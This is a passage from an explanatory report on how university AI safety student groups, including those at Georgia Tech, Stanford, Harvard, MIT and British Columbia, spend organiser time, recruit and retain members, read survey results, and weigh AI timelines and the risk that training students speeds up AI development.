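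Georgia Tech's organisers replied that hardly any of their applicants fit this description, estimating that fewer than 5 percent of the new undergraduates who volunteered for research had no previous exposure to it. They preferred to reserve places for the best people, put them on strong teams and help them produce their first published work in AI safety, which the organisers thought would do more to get those students hired. Both sides could be right about their own universities. A group could find out which view fits its own members by asking applicants what research they have done.

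The two groups also disagreed about how much time they had. The Chicago organiser expected a beginner to need at least three years to reach a good research organisation, even with this help, and accepted that this would be too slow if AI advanced as fast as some forecasts suggested. The organiser thought such rapid progress unlikely, and argued that student groups could have more influence if AI advanced more slowly. Georgia Tech planned to spend less time training new undergraduates and more on graduate students, who might only need to redirect research they were already doing.

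Groups can also use their own programs to prepare members for outside ones. SPAR advises technical applicants to complete the ARENA curriculum and try replicating papers, and MATS recommends SPAR and ARENA. British Columbia's new organisers planned to list the skills that programs such as SPAR look for, teach some of them in the group's courses, and add a small project to each course, such as a blog post or a replication. This time they would choose the project ideas in advance and specify what finished work should look like.

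## How organisers divide their time between newcomers and members

Most organisers are students with courses of their own, so the time they spend training or mentoring members leaves less for newcomers. They know fairly well how long each activity takes, but much less about what it achieves.

### What newcomers and members cost

The Stanford plan, *The Tree of Life*, includes a very rough estimate of what one organiser could do in ten hours a week.

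| Task | Hours a week | People served |
|---|---|---|
| Leading two reading groups | 4 | 16 fellows |
| Holding five half-hour one-to-one meetings | 2.5 | 5 core members |
| Organising one event | 3.5 | the same 5 members, or more |

On these figures, a fellow takes up a quarter of an hour of organiser time a week. A member takes up half an hour if only the one-to-one meetings count, and 1.2 hours if the event is just for those five people. Four organisers who put on one event a week for 20 members would spend about 0.7 hours on each member, because a bigger group can share an event but not one-to-one meetings. A member may also stay for years, while a fellow stops taking up time when the course ends.

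The estimate leaves out preparation, and Mukobi expected most of the critical work to come before term. In autumn 2022, the 13 introductory groups at Harvard and MIT each met for two hours a week, or 26 hours in total, but the organisers together worked more than 120 hours a week, including time on advertising, retreats and other programs. Mukobi probably wouldn't recommend the Stanford plan to a new group unless it had an established effective altruism group behind it or at least four part-time organisers.

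Money can take some of this work off students, and the Harvard and MIT groups have received a lot of it through their parent organisation, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2023), a foundation's grant record, lists $550,000 for the Harvard group in November 2023. Good Ventures also lists $612,470 for the MIT group's running costs and office in December 2023, and its *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2024) lists $1,170,000 for both groups' running costs. Open Philanthropy reports separate grants for office space of $151,678 at Harvard and $143,751 at MIT. These five grants total about $2.6 million. Open Philanthropy gave a further $387,741 for the parent organisation's wider outreach and education, including support for the two groups.

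The parent organisation, Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, also hires professionals. Its 2026 job advert, *Workshops and Events Lead*, is for someone to run the Harvard–MIT workshops. The organisation holds five a year, each with about 40 participants and ten guests, and plans to hold eight. The person hired will find venues, invite researchers and design the sessions, work that students would do at most universities.

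Most groups have far fewer resources than Harvard's. When Kairos introduced its Pathfinder Fellowship, it offered each group $500 to start with, then longer-term funding for expenses such as meals and room bookings, based on a budget drafted with a mentor. Only some graduate organisers could get a stipend for their time. If a group like this copies Harvard's retreats and large introductory course, its organisers will have little time left for members.

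### Georgia Tech's case for both

Georgia Tech's group has published figures that can support either side. Yixiong and Parv estimated that fewer than 20 percent of fellows in 2024–25 became engaged members. The course had 16 groups of six to eight students, and each group met for nine hours in total (90 minutes a week for six weeks). At that rate, a group of eight would produce at most 1.6 engaged members, and each would take at least five and a half hours of meetings. On the Stanford figures, the same time would support an existing member for five to eleven weeks, which is a strong reason to look after the members a group already has.

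The next year's organisers of Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative went further, advising other groups to "build around exceptional people". More than 15 members had entered paid fellowships or full-time jobs since the group's previous report. The organisers argued that people need frequent contact before they will consider changing careers, and that reading blogs and listening to speakers is not enough. They looked for reliable people who had done something impressive in their own field and would change their plans when they saw new evidence. They recommended these people for projects, sent them to workshops and told them they would make good organisers.

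They called one-to-one meetings probably the most underused tool a group has. In these meetings, organisers can find out what a student thinks about AI risk and give career advice that fits. The group's leaders held about four a week with new people. In one case, Yixiong met Parv at a dinner and made him an organiser within about a week. Parv went on to the Astra Fellowship, a research program, and is now chief of staff at METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. A meeting with a student called Glenn about his research led to further conversations, and he is now at MATS and starting an organisation.

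These stories don't show how often such meetings work. Four a week would come to more than 100 over an academic year, and the organisers describe three successes. They also say that almost everyone who completed a competitive fellowship, or seems likely to stay in the field, showed an interest in AI safety early on. Organisers may have been good at spotting people who would have entered the field anyway. Even so, a meeting takes only half an hour, and an introduction at the right moment could save such a student months.

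Some evidence from outside Georgia Tech points the same way. Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) collects accounts from people now in the field. Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, which funds university groups, and acknowledges choosing the examples selectively. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, recalled that students in the Harvard group "made sure to bump me to apply to things", and believed this had made a difference. Adam Kaufman got to know the head of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, at a Harvard group retreat and now works there. Both described personal attention, but they also needed a group to join.

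More than 90 percent of Georgia Tech's organisers and engaged members in 2024–25 had been fellows, which supports spending time on newcomers. This is compatible with the low rate at which fellows become engaged members. For example, if 18 of 100 fellows become engaged members and two more people join by another route, 90 percent of engaged members are former fellows. A group that cut its course to save time would lose its main source of members, at least until it found another.

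Students who were already keen would probably take the course too, so the 90 percent figure does not prove that it persuaded anyone. Still, the organisers called their introductory fellowships their "most impactful" offering in 2025–26 because they found talented people through them. Because selection was so noisy, they recommended running more groups whenever there were enough promising applicants. Mukobi had made a similar argument at Stanford. If a few exceptional people matter most, a group that reaches more students will miss fewer of them, as long as some would not have discovered the field on their own.

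Larger discussion groups can help organisers reach more newcomers without many more hours, because a facilitator spends the same time whatever the group's size. At Georgia Tech, about half of the technical fellows were still attending at the end of the course, compared with 85 percent of the policy fellows. The organisers thought discussions worked best with five or six people, so they suggested starting technical groups with 10 to 12 and policy groups with six to eight. However, groups of that size may have put some people off at Harvard and MIT.

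Georgia Tech's organisers continued to run their fellowship and advised concentrating the remaining time on a few people. They also gave finance and logistics to newer organisers so that those who knew the field best could spend their time with promising students. Delegating this work is probably the most useful part of their advice for a small group, because it frees time for members without turning newcomers away.

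### Why there is no success rate

Dividing Georgia Tech's 15 placements by the 150 or more people it accepted in 2025–26 doesn't show that one fellow in ten gets a position, because the two figures cover different people. Someone who got a job that year may have taken the course two years earlier, and a fellow from that spring may not apply for a position until after graduation. Parv became an organiser after a dinner, and Glenn came to the leaders' attention through his research. The group's figures by semester also include 27 fellows who weren't students, some of whom may already have had careers.

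To measure its real success rate, a group would have to follow everyone who started in one semester and record what they were doing a few years later. Even then, organisers would not know how many would have found the same jobs without the group. In 2023, Bergal's team asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. A quarter named a university group among their top four influences, more than named anything else. The team found some respondents through organisations that do this kind of outreach, which may have raised the figure. The survey also can't show how many group members never enter the field, because it sampled only people who had reached it or were close to it.

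### Career plans at British Columbia

The University of British Columbia's group tried to measure whether its introductory course changed people's plans. At the first and last sessions, it asked participants to rate from one to five how strongly they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average rose from 3.41 among 22 people to 3.69 among 16, and the median stayed at 3.5.

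The whole rise, from an average of 3.41 across 22 answers to 3.69 across 16, could have come from people leaving. If the 16 were all among the original 22 and gave the same answers both times, the other six contributed about 16 of the original 75 points, an average of about 2.7. That is slightly below the middle of the scale, as one might expect of people who lost interest in the course.

It is also possible that the course had a small effect. If the six who left had been as keen as everyone else, the average among those who stayed would have risen by 0.28, equivalent to four or five of them each moving up one point. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check which happened. The Harvard group's much larger reported increase in 2022 has the same problem. Another group could avoid it by asking participants to put the same made-up code on both forms, which would match the answers without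 revealing names.

Josh had hoped that strong arguments about AI risk would be enough to redirect a lot of students, because many give little thought to their careers. Neither the survey nor his impression as a facilitator supported this. He suggested that students saw few jobs they could realistically get, and that the group had no well-known alumni to show otherwise. Some had financial or family pressures, and others might need months or years to absorb the arguments. About seven former participants now work in AI safety, and the founders guess that the group influenced at least some of their career decisions.

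If Josh is right about the obstacles, a second introductory course would do little to help a student who already accepts the arguments but cannot see a way into the field. Meeting someone who has moved into it might help more. The new organisers plan regular one-to-one meetings and monthly dinners with people in Vancouver who work on AI safety.

### How much time students have

Many organisers also base their decisions on AI timelines, or forecasts of when AI will be able to do most human work. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, an early 2025 post, argued that efforts to bring people into the field have a deadline, because human safety researchers will be largely obsolete once AI can do nearly all remote jobs. One forecast it cited gave a 50 percent chance of reaching that forecast's own milestone by the end of 2027. The post advised groups to concentrate on graduate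 students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two or three years. It favoured selective training and small gatherings, and suggested governance as an alternative for technical students who would need more time.

Georgia Tech's organisers had similar reasons for shifting towards graduate students, and their admissions figures for 2025–26 are consistent with that shift. In the autumn, when places were short, the technical fellowship accepted 27 percent of undergraduate applicants and half of the master's and PhD applicants. In the spring, when it had more places, it accepted about three-quarters of both undergraduate and master's applicants and all six PhD applicants. The graduate students may have been stronger candidates in the autumn, but undergraduates' chances of acceptance fell most when places were short.

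A commenter on the 2025 post thought it exaggerated the difference. The commenter wrote that people with little experience in AI safety had often done some of the best work, and that undergraduates would often look more promising than graduate students over a two-year period. The post's author found this encouraging, since undergraduates are easier to involve.

Short timelines also make organisers' time more valuable. According to the post, the most impactful careers from student groups had often been the organisers', and organisers should not give up full-time research to do more organising. Another commenter regretted much of the time spent starting a club in college, because direct work had turned out to matter more. The founders of the British Columbia group suggest choosing programs that also help organisers, such as a reading group on papers they already want to read.

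Some people doubted from the start that clubs were worth the effort. *Many university community builders are considering pivoting their groups hard towards AI safety* argued that it would be hard to sustain a community around a cause in which fewer than 1 percent of members could get jobs. It proposed that organisers work on recruitment instead, and its author suggested leaving most of the training to shared online courses and workshops for students from many universities. An organiser from Georgia Tech replied that general AI clubs do well even though good AI jobs are hard to get, and that people engage more with local, in-person activities.

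By September 2026, Kairos had become more optimistic about students. It reported that its most promising participants now start making an impact in about five to nine months, compared with its earlier estimate of one to three years. The earlier estimate had led it to consider moving away from early-career people. It also announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years' work, and it is putting more into university groups, including money for regional organisers who would each support several groups.

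This estimate covers only the people Kairos considers most promising, perhaps the top 10 percent in SPAR and the top 30 percent in Pathfinder. Kairos thinks they move faster mainly because the problem feels more urgent, and some have dropped out of university or left well-paid jobs to do so. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to how fast a typical fellow moves, and a group should be careful about presenting these decisions as an example. The estimate does weaken the argument that undergraduates as a whole will take too long to be useful.

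Kairos also reported that SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. Many of the additional applications were weak, but the number of strong ones rose too. A student group may no longer need to spend as much time persuading newcomers that AI risk is real. But its members will face more competition for places in outside programs, so it will need something to offer those who are turned down.

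The skills in demand have changed as well. Kairos believes the field's biggest shortage is of generalists who can run programs, manage projects and start organisations, rather than of researchers. But MATS concluded from 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 that organisations lacked senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. Both shortages can exist at once, but a student group can do more about the first, because running a reading course or a retreat is already generalist work and few undergraduates will soon be able to supervise research. Georgia Tech tries out potential organisers for two weeks, partly because operations work shows who is conscientious and quick to respond. For a student who wants a generalist career, time spent organising may be less of a sacrifice than it was for the commenter who regretted it.

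Kairos considers short in-person workshops the best way it knows to get people who have already learned about AI safety into full-time work. It now runs the Global Challenges Project, a workshop series, and expected to hold six workshops of about 30 people between June and November 2026. Kairos has an interest in promoting its own program and didn't compare it with other approaches. But the founders of the British Columbia group decided to start it after attending one of these workshops in 2024. Sending a member to a workshop also takes an organiser very little time.

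### Whether training speeds up AI development

Some people worry that training students in AI safety will help AI companies build more powerful systems. A commenter on Kairos's announcement asked how Kairos would prevent this. The commenter was concerned about students who become safety researchers as well as those who switch to capabilities work, since better safety research might let companies develop AI faster.

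An organiser of another university group replied that Kairos screens applicants for people who care about making AI go well, and that its programs also train people for policy work. Like Mukobi, the organiser argued that training one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher would probably still be worthwhile.

The commenter was not satisfied, and asked what would happen if AI progress needed nine capabilities researchers for every safety researcher. If there were 90 capabilities researchers and 10 safety researchers, and a program trained ten more of each, the number of safety researchers would double while the number of capabilities researchers grew by only a ninth. AI development would still speed up if a shortage of safety researchers had been holding companies back. The reply works only if such a shortage does not slow capabilities much, or if the added safety research reduces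 danger by more than the faster development increases it. The commenter wanted a serious program that encouraged people to leave jobs where they were making things worse.

This concern applies most to machine learning training and least to reading groups or policy work. One of the Harvard organisers advised against teaching machine learning to people who would "just go off and work in capabilities" and, like the Oxford organisers, suggested starting with safety material. Mukobi also wanted organisers to use one-to-one meetings to discuss the risks of particular job offers, which is feasible with a handful of members but hardly with a hundred fellows.
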